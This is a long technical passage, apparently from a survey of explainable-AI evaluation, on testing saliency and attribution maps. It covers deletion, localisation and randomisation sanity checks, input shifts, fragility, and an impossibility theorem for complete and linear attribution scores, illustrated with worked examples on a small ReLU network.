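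Even a perfect score on harder pictures would show that a map matches an object's outline, not that it is faithful to the network. The map that led researchers to the seal and the boat behind ResNet-50's "killer whale" label would fail a localisation test based on the shark's outline. But a map that fills the outline would be wrong if the network relied only on the fin.

Localisation and removal tests can also rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Su and Luo's LRP-based method did better than attention rollout when they removed patches. In their ImageNet localisation test, however, its overlap with the object's outline was only 0.20, against 0.36 for rollout. Of the region it selected, 91% lay on the object, but that region covered only 22% of the object. The overlap score was low because the method left out the rest, which the network may not have needed.

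### Data with a known answer

Artificial data can provide something closer to a correct answer than a human outline does. CLEVR-XAI (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022) pairs computer-drawn scenes of simple coloured shapes with questions such as "What colour is the small sphere?" The program that draws each scene also records which object the question is about, and the relevance should fall on that object. The colours are random, so a network can hardly answer reliably without using it. The network may also use other objects, for example to work out which sphere is the small one, so deciding which region counts as correct is partly a matter of judgement.

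FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) goes further by measuring what the network uses. Its cartoon birds have five kinds of parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program that draws them can draw the same bird again without its wings, so no removed pixels need to be filled in. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered picture resembles images the network was trained on. One then compares the fall in the class score with the relevance that the map assigned to the wings. A third approach is to train the network to respond to a planted trigger, as *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* does.

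A method that works on cartoon birds may still fail on photographs, where the evidence is less tidy and the networks are larger. According to the overview by Nishankar and colleagues, neither CLEVR-XAI nor FunnyBirds covers the newer transformer designs on which Grad-CAM's results varied most.

### A measure that could not rank the methods

Deletion ignores the size of the scores, but faithfulness correlation takes it into account. One removes a random set S of portions, records how far the target score falls, and adds up the relevance of the removed portions. After repeating this with many sets, one computes the correlation between the two lists of numbers:

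correlation of Σ Rᵢ (over i in S) with f(x) − f(x without S)

For a linear model with zero as the filler, the contributions wᵢxᵢ give a perfect correlation of 1.

In the August benchmark, the average correlation for every combination of method and network was between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test found no evidence that any method differed from the others (p = 0.57). A related measure, which removes the portions in steps, separated the methods slightly better, but its results were inconsistent across networks. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT-S.

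The HiLRP paper also reports that faithfulness correlation was indistinguishable from noise across 118 combinations of network and method. This does not count as a replication, because all four of its authors also wrote the benchmark paper, the range of correlations is identical to the last digit, and most of the localisation figures for older methods are the same. Their accounts of the shared data also conflict. The HiLRP paper reports using 100 images for its full comparison, while the benchmark paper reports 1,000. The HiLRP paper attributes Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to the lack of a final feature map with positions, but the benchmark paper reports a check that found a 7 × 7 grid.

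The HiLRP paper attributes the near-zero correlations to the networks, which it describes as so robust that covering an important region hardly changes the logit. The settings of the test offer a simpler explanation. Each removal in the benchmark affected 224 values, less than half a percent of the picture, and there were only 20 removals per image. For 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation has a standard deviation of about

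1/√19 ≈ 0.23

In the benchmark, the typical spread between images was 0.234, which is what chance alone would produce. ResNet-50's correlations were also close to zero, so the problem is not specific to transformers. The conclusion is limited to these settings, and other sizes and numbers of removals are left to future work.

The benchmark also takes the absolute value of every score before testing, which limits what it shows about backward methods. The same mistake made the absolute order lose in the shark example, and it affects gradient × input and LRP more than Grad-CAM, whose scores are never negative. The benchmark hardly tests LRP, because the standard software for the original rules did not support parts of the modern networks and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, where it scored 0.83 in the pointing game.

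The benchmark's evidence that rankings change between networks is stronger. If the methods ranked in the same order in the pointing game on every network, the rank correlation between networks would be 1. The average was 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. The pointing game is a crude measure, but a method's rank on ResNet-50 is a weak guide to its rank on other networks.

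The HiLRP paper compares each map with Shapley values instead of using faithfulness correlation. It estimates these values by removing segments of the image in 64 random orders. On 50 images and a small Swin network, the rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for integrated gradients. On EfficientViT-B2, the correlations were 0.42, 0.08 and 0.28, respectively. The margin is about 0.06, so only the large differences are meaningful. Shapley values are clearly defined, but they too depend on what replaces a removed segment.

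### Removing words from a text

One can remove a token from a text by deleting it, setting its embedding to zero or replacing it with another token. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, used zero embeddings to compare attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They removed the top-ranked tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Then they kept only the top-ranked tokens and measured how much of that probability remained. The table shows the area under the probability curve in the second test minus the area in the first, so higher is better.

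| Ranking by | Completing facts | Questions about a text | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient was worse than a random order on two of the three tasks. Average attention weights beat integrated gradients on all three. They were evidently good at finding the tokens that the model needed, though this does not make them measures of each token's contribution. The new method starts from the output weights of the target token and sends them backward through the network, using AttnLRP's treatment of softmax. It came first on all three tasks, but its own developers ran the test and did not compare it with any LRP method.

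Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zero embeddings may take the model outside the data it was trained on. They checked their scores against a second kind of intervention, which overwrites activations inside the network, and the two agreed well (a correlation of 0.80). But this check covered attention heads, so it doesn't show whether the results for tokens depend on using zero embeddings.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested that dependence with two simpler kinds of scores, attention and gradients. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and removed the rest either by deletion, which cuts them out, or by infill, which replaces them with tokens from other examples in the dataset. They measured how much of the prediction survived, then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction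 than the top-ranked tokens did.

Their illustration is "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which a model rates positive with a probability of 0.78. An empty text gets 0.50. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" are the top-ranked words, deleting the rest leaves a probability of 0.72, and infill leaves 0.61. The share of the signal that survives is

deletion: (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

infill: (0.61 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.39

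The win rates are 92% and 68%, so whether the same two words look like strong or weak evidence depends on how they are removed.

In the main experiment, with seven language models and four English datasets, the largest gap between deletion and infill was 44 percentage points. When a version of Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill. On long film reviews, the same model had the higher win rate under infill, 91.8% compared with 71.3% under deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, whereas infill preserves its length. They require a win rate of at least 55% for positive evidence, and switching between deletion and infill moved attention across that threshold in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. They recommend reporting both results and treating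 any gap as uncertainty about the method.

Comparing against random sets matters as much as the second kind of removal. Removing most of a text nearly always changes the prediction, so a large change alone does not show that the ranking was good. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used the gradient, which often gave its highest scores to function words such as "a". On one dataset and three models, Basu and Chakraborty also found no correlation between win rates and agreement with the words that people had marked as the reason for an answer. Similarly, an image heatmap that matches an object's outline is not necessarily faithful to the network. Their experiments on text did not include integrated gradients or LRP.

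### Methods trained to pass the test

One can train a method specifically to achieve a low deletion score. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce relevance maps for a frozen image classifier. The second network scores every pixel, and the training program averages the scores within each square of a grid and ranks the squares. It then covers the top-ranked squares, runs the classifier and adjusts the second network so that the class probability falls faster. It also trains the second network on insertion, so that the probability rises faster.

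Ranking has no useful derivative, because a small change in the scores leaves the order unchanged until two squares suddenly swap places. Schinagl and colleagues therefore use a soft ranking during training, in which a square can belong partly to the top k and is then partly covered. The classifier's response changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can improve them.

The test used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ViT-B/16. The figures below are for the predicted class and are averaged over black, mean-coloured and blurred fillers.

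| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| Trained network | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| Trained network, three more steps on each image | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

The trained network beat both backward methods in the table, and after training it was nearly as fast as Grad-CAM. It learned from the classifier's outputs on covered images, so a method can score well on deletion and insertion without tracing a prediction back through the layers. This also weakens the scores as evidence, because a map can do well on deletion for reasons that have little to do with the intact photograph. For example, Schinagl and colleagues warn that a network trained to rank single pixels would exploit the classifier's weaknesses instead of finding meaningful regions,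 so they rank squares 8 to 32 pixels wide, shift the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks. They report that ROAD and a comparison with object outlines also favour their method.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea mainly to the internal parts of language models, such as attention heads and neurons. The method uses pairs of prompts with different correct answers. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring parts alone and moves the others toward their values on the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the answer to the first prompt. Because k varies, the method learns one ranking that works for both small and large sets of parts. Taking the replacement values from a real prompt avoids blank inputs, though a mixture of two prompts can still be unusual.

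The method scored 5.6 on the hidden test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public contest for finding the parts of a model that a task depends on. The runner-up scored 1.95. On the public test set, the method also beat gradient × input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP. Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark's score has no upper limit, so very high values for some set sizes can hide poor ones for others, and that even a random order earns about 0.25. They therefore added a measure that counts how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets.

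The method is also mathematically related to the backward methods. The gradient in its first training step is a version of gradient × input, shifted so that the scores average zero. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are a similarly shifted version of integrated gradients. Further training moves the scores away from both and improves the ranking, which suggests that the two older methods give rough first estimates of which parts of the input the model can do without.

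These methods are only partly comparable. Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking for a whole task, such as choosing the right name in a sentence, and does not explain single predictions. Schinagl's network does, but it needs training data and must be retrained for every classifier. Gradient × input and LRP need no training data or extra training, and the signs and sizes of their scores are meant to divide the prediction among the inputs. But methods trained on removal now do better at finding the portions whose removal changes the output most.

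## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned, and are they stable?

Unlike deletion tests, which change the input, another kind of test keeps the input and replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, destroying what the network has learned. If the map of a shark photograph looks the same afterwards, it cannot show what the network learned about sharks.

### Randomising the network

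In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The weight test replaces the network's weights with random values one layer at a time, from the top layer down, and recomputes the map after each step until the whole network is random. The label test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. These networks were trained until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, but they did no better than guessing on new images. If a map looks the same for such a network and for one trained on the true labels, it doesn't reflect any real connection between images and labels.

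They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a photograph classifier, and both tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, using both the signed scores and their absolute values. For photographs they added two measures designed for images. One, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

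The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the weight test their maps stayed the same however many layers were random. This was partly due to a bug, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed had kept the maps identical when the early layers changed. In their own runs, though, the guided backpropagation maps still did not depend on the last layers, which determine the class.

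Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The rank correlation between the original maps and those from the randomized network stayed high for absolute values, but when signs were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

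The same thing can happen in the small network. Suppose we replace its output weights of 2 and −2 with random values of −2 and 1. At (1, 2), the two neurons still have the values 3 and 1, but f is now −5 and gradient × input gives (1, −6) instead of (−4, 8). The order of the two inputs reverses if we rank them by signed score, but x₂ comes first both times if we rank them by absolute value. The effect is stronger on images, because a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result.

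Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's patterns into the map. They add that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network. The maps from guided backpropagation looked very similar to the edge detector's output. Edges often lie on the object a person would expect to matter, so such a map can seem convincing even though it contains no information about the prediction.

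### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why this happens in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They start with a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. For each small patch of the image, the backward pass adds up the convolutional layer's filters (small sets of weights). Guided backpropagation includes a filter only if it was active on that patch and has a positive output weight.

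A filter w is active on a patch y if w·y > 0, meaning it points at least roughly in the patch's direction. Random filters are equally likely to lean to either side of that direction, so their sideways parts cancel in the sum, leaving a vector that points in the patch's direction. Placing these sums at the patches' original positions reproduces the image, whichever class is being explained. The plain gradient also includes active filters with negative output weights, which are as common as those with positive weights, so the two groups cancel and leave noise.

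The reconstruction needs many filters compared with the size of a patch. A patch of 3 × 3 colour pixels contains 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every neuron covers the entire image, and even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in a convolutional network.

In a trained network, the filters no longer point in all directions. Many in the first layer respond to edges, so the map recovers only the patches with edges and looks like a clean line drawing of the photograph. In VGG-16, the neurons of the first fully connected layer all send back nearly the same picture, so the map hardly depends on how the class weights combine them.

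Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Randomising the fully connected layers also left the guided backpropagation map almost unchanged.

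### Why positive-only rules give every class the same map

LRP's z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions, fails the weight test for a different reason. Sixt and colleagues write the backward pass as a product of matrices, one per layer:

map = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

Here v is the relevance at the output. Each column of a matrix Z lists the shares that one neuron passes to the neurons below it. Under the z⁺ rule, the shares in a column are nonnegative and add up to 1.

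Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 0.6 of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 0.4 to the second, while the second passes 0.3 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.7 to the second. The table shows how a relevance of 1 is passed down when it starts at one of two classes.

| Layers crossed | Starting at "shark" | Starting at "killer whale" | Difference in the first score |
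|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.027 |
| 4 | (0.433, 0.567) | (0.425, 0.575) | 0.008 |

Each layer mixes the two neurons' relevance, so both maps approach (3/7, 4/7), or about (0.429, 0.571). After four layers, a viewer could not tell them apart.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, apart from a few special cases such as matrices with orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix has the form c·γᵀ, where c and γ are lists of numbers, so

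(c·γᵀ)·v = c·(γᵀ·v)

The expression in the last brackets is a single number, so the class can change the strength or the overall sign of the map, but not its pattern, c. In simulations with random positive matrices, the columns became identical to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron above passes 1.5 to the neuron directly below it and −0.5 to the other, the relevance scores for the two classes are (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5) after two layers. The difference between them doubles with every layer, which keeps the classes distinct but also amplifies small fluctuations.

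Sixt and colleagues measured this effect in three real networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images for each. They sent pairs of random relevance vectors down from the top layer and recorded how closely the vectors aligned along the way. The two vectors ended up pointing in almost exactly the same direction with the z⁺ rule, and also with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, even though that rule has negative shares. With α = 5 and β = 4, the vectors aligned less strongly on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy. The vectors did not converge with the basic rule or DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when the researchers removed this interaction, its vectors converged too.

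The same division appeared when maps for a random class were compared with maps for the true one. The converging methods produced nearly identical maps for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Photographs with a single object hide the problem, because a map that outlines the object looks right for the correct class.

Using different rules at different depths helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues combined the basic rule in the fully connected layers with the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed how bright each region was but not the details inside it. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the maps still converged across the whole image. Sixt and colleagues did not test the combination of ε and γ rules that later LRP guides recommend.

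The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which keeps the negative weights and blocks only negative signals. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes the insensitivity in both cases to an alignment that carries through the layers, so changing the weights alters the map only if it destroys that alignment.

### What randomisation leaves intact

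Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to invent LRP, criticized the weight test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared it with a deletion test that covers image regions with blurred patches. On the deletion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than those three on the weight test.

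One reason is that the usual similarity measures reward noise. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Random noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so this factor is also close to zero. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Raw gradients resemble noise in deep ReLU networks, so their good scores may owe something to this.

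Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of empty water, no layer above them can, so the patch's relevance should stay low. In residual networks, randomising a layer also leaves the connections that bypass it intact. After the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits were still strongly correlated with the original ones, so it was correct for a map to change little.

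Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons are connected to a neuron above by random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%. Regions that strongly excite the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map both before and after randomisation.

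Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they would use the test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the map, not to rank methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings but still uses it to compare versions of an LRP variant. It randomises the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, gets SSIM values between about 0.45 and 0.56, and rates the version whose maps changed most as the best. No threshold exists for judging such values, because nobody knows how similar two correct maps should be.

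The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. A trained network should rely on that object, while a random network has no reason to. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed the check on these pictures. The map can change more here than on an ordinary photograph, where the object is often also the place with the most edges.

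A small change can be enough for a method to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes scores for every class, lets the classes compete for each pixel and zeroes out the pixels deemed irrelevant. With this step, gradient × input and LRP pass. Sixt and colleagues object to related methods that subtract the relevance of competing classes, because these methods increase the differences between classes without stopping the underlying convergence.

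*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the test. Its Smooth version averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the effect of random fluctuations. Its Efficient version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. A program that always drew noise would not score well on this version, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation.

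Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. A pass shows that the weights affect the scores, but the scores may still describe this effect incorrectly. A failure is more informative, provided that the network's output changed and the test kept the signs of the scores. A method that gives the same map for a trained network and for one whose last layers are random cannot explain why the trained network chose its class.

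### Results for transformers

Recent papers on image transformers mostly use the weight test to check their own new methods. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of DeiT-small from the top down, which destroyed its maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation, measured with two kinds of correlation. Each paper either ignores the signs of its correlations or shows example pictures, and neither result is much evidence about LRP or gradients in transformers.

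*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared several methods after randomising all the weights of a vision transformer. Integrated gradients changed most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the old and new maps. The network's built-in relevance map ranked the patches very differently after randomisation. The rank correlation was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the map's cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map clearly fails to depend on the learned weights.

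Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative scores. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank three patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99, because both consist mostly of the same constant background. A version of attention rollout that uses gradients also had a similarity close to 1 in this test, although its ranking of the patches got worse.

*Playing the Network Backward* proposes comparing the routes that relevance takes through the network instead of the finished maps. Different routes can end at the same pixels, so a map may stay stable even when the computation behind it changes.

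### Shifting the input

A map can also change when the network's behaviour does not. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add a constant to every input, a common preprocessing step, without changing the predictions. They require the map to stay the same too, a property they call input invariance, and show that many methods lack it.

In the small network, let a new input u₁ = x₁ − 2 replace x₁, and add biases that cancel the shift:

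h₁ = max(0, u₁ + x₂ + 2)

h₂ = max(0, 3·u₁ − x₂ + 6)

The old input (1, 2) becomes (−1, 2). Both neurons have the same values, the output is still 4, and the gradient is still (−4, 4). But gradient × input changes from (−4, 8) to (4, 8), so the first input now seems to support the prediction instead of opposing it.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also give (4, 8) in the new coding. They return to (−4, 8) if the baseline moves to (−2, 0), the point that corresponds to the old zero. The change in scores therefore comes from an implicit choice of baseline. Gradient × input has no setting for the baseline, so changing the coding also changes the baseline without warning.

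### Small changes and the shape of the function

Ghorbani and Abid (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that two images can look the same to a person and receive the same label but very different maps. This held for gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) found the same fragility in text classifiers. Someone could exploit this fragility to draw attention away from the parts of the input that mattered, so a map is weak evidence when the person who supplied the input has an interest in what the map shows.

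The cause lies in how quickly the gradient turns. For a smooth function and a small change δ in the input,

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + H·δ

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives and describes how strongly the function curves. If the curvature is large, a tiny δ can change the gradient a great deal while the output stays nearly constant. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes this through the surface of all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so it swings round wherever the surface bends sharply. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

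The small network has such a kink at (1, 3), where h₂ switches on or off. Compare two inputs that lie on either side of it:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 3.01) | 8 | (2, 2) | (1.98, 6.02) |
| (1.01, 3.01) | 8 | (−4, 4) | (−4.04, 12.04) |

The inputs differ by 0.02 in x₁ and the outputs are exactly equal, but the first score changes sign. Both gradients are correct, because with x₂ at 3.01 the output rises until x₁ reaches about 1.003 and then falls. A method that gave both inputs the same sensitivity would be wrong about at least one of them.

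An unstable map may therefore accurately describe an unstable function. A map may also be stable because it ignores the function, as when guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for the panda and the "busby" although the prediction had changed. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) concludes that new explanation methods are not enough and that the models must become more robust.

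One way to reduce the curvature is to replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(β·z))

A smaller β gives a gentler bend. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that this replacement, together with smoother pooling, made maps more reliable on a measure that compares the scores with changes in the output. With β = 10 in the small network, the gradients at the two points become about (−0.4, 2.8) and (−1.3, 3.1), which are much closer together. But these gradients describe the smoothed network rather than the original one. At (0.99, 3.01), the smoothed gradient for x₁ is negative, although increasing x₁ slightly in the original network raises the output.

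## What can be predicted from a score about a changed input?

People often use relevance scores to predict how the output would change if the input were different. If an applicant's address gets a large negative score in a credit rating, for example, they might conclude that another address would have raised the rating. We can check such predictions in the small network by changing an input and computing f again.

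### All the scores for one prediction

Setting x₁ to zero leaves f at 2·2 − 2·0 = 4, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 8, to 2·1 − 2·3 = −4. The Shapley values with baseline (0, 0) average each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be restored, which gives (−4 + 0)/2 = −2 for x₁ and (4 + 8)/2 = 6 for x₂. The table lists these results alongside those of the other methods.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | What the scores describe |
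|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −4 | 4 | – | Effect of a very small change |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.47 | −2.5 | 3.5 | – | The same, averaged over noisy copies |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 4 | Only the signals that stay positive on the way back |
| Gradient × input, basic LRP rule, integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −4 | 8 | 4 | Change along the straight line from (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | Change along the straight line from (1, 1) |
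| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT from (−1, 1) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4 | Change from (−1, 1) |
| LRP, ε = 1 | −1.2 | 4 | 2.8 | Shares of the output, reduced at weak neurons |
| LRP, γ = 1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 | Shares of the output, favouring positive contributions |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 | Shares of the output, positive contributions only |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | −2.67 | 14.67 | 12 | Positive contributions doubled, negative ones subtracted |
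| Setting one input to zero | 0 | 8 | 8 | Effect of removing that input alone |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | −2 | 6 | 4 | Average effect over both orders of restoring the inputs |

Removing x₁ does not change the output, but its score ranges from −4 to 1.33 across methods whose scores all add up to 4. The range is this wide even without guided backpropagation, whose scores add up to 4 only by coincidence, and the other two baselines.

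No single number can describe how f depends on x₁. With x₂ fixed at 2, f is 4 when x₁ is 0, rises and then returns to 4 when x₁ is 1, and keeps falling after that. The gradient correctly predicts that a small increase from 1 will lower f. The removal score correctly predicts that setting x₁ to 0 will leave f at 4, but reading it as "x₁ doesn't matter" would be wrong for every value in between. The scores that add up to 4 correctly predict the change in f when both inputs return to a baseline where f is 0 or, for LRP, describe how its rule divides the output. They don't predict the effect of changing one input.

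### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem seen in the small network is general. It cites a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone are not enough to support such conclusions.

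It applies to methods with two properties. The first is completeness, with the average output taking the place of f(x′) if there are several baselines. The second is linearity, in a special sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_N(x_N)

then the score of input i must be the score it would get from fᵢ alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

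The user wants to know how f behaves when one input moves by at most δ from its current value, and must decide from the scores alone between two possibilities, such as "f rises" and "f falls". The theorem also assumes that some baseline values lie outside this range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within the range with linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

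A network with one input is enough to see why the scores can't settle the question. Let the input be x = 2, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.5. Consider three functions that run in straight lines between these points:

| Function | x = 0 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 | x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Flat near 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling near 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

By completeness, the score is f(2) − f(0) = 1 in all three cases. Adding the same function of other inputs to each leaves the score at 1, by linearity. The score can also change when the function near x = 2 does not. If the falling function started from −5 instead of 0, its score would be 6.

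Suppose a user decides between "rises" and "falls" by any rule based on the score, perhaps with a coin toss. The rule gets the same score for the rising and the falling function, so it must answer "rises" with the same probability p for both. It is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. For the worst-case model on each side, therefore,

P(right when f rises) + P(right when f falls) ≤ 1

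Guessing without looking at the scores achieves exactly 1. No rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee anything better.

The gradient at x = 2 is 1, 0 and −1 for the three functions, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to an input if the range of changes is small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail even then. The gradient has no such guarantee for larger changes.

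Many LRP rules fall outside the theorem because they lack one of the two properties, but that does not make them more informative. For example, if we build the three functions from the ReLUs max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1.5), the z⁺ rule also gives a score of 1 for each function, because it passes the whole output of 1 to the only input.

Integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, so the theorem does not prove, as Sarpong and Commey say it does, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because a linear explanation can hardly capture a model with very many linear pieces. But the functions in the table have at most one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* also has its own impossibility result for simple functions with a group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead of individual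 ones. In the small network, a single score of 4 for x₁ and x₂ together would correctly predict the effect of removing both.

### How often the scores mislead

A worst-case theorem does not show how often scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate this for a simple family of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, the input x = 1, and baselines with an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6. The score and the slope are

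score = 0.4·a − 1

slope = 2·a − 1

When a is between 0.5 and 2.5, the slope is positive but the score is negative. This happens in about 30% of the draws, so anyone who used the sign of the score to predict the direction of change would be wrong that often.

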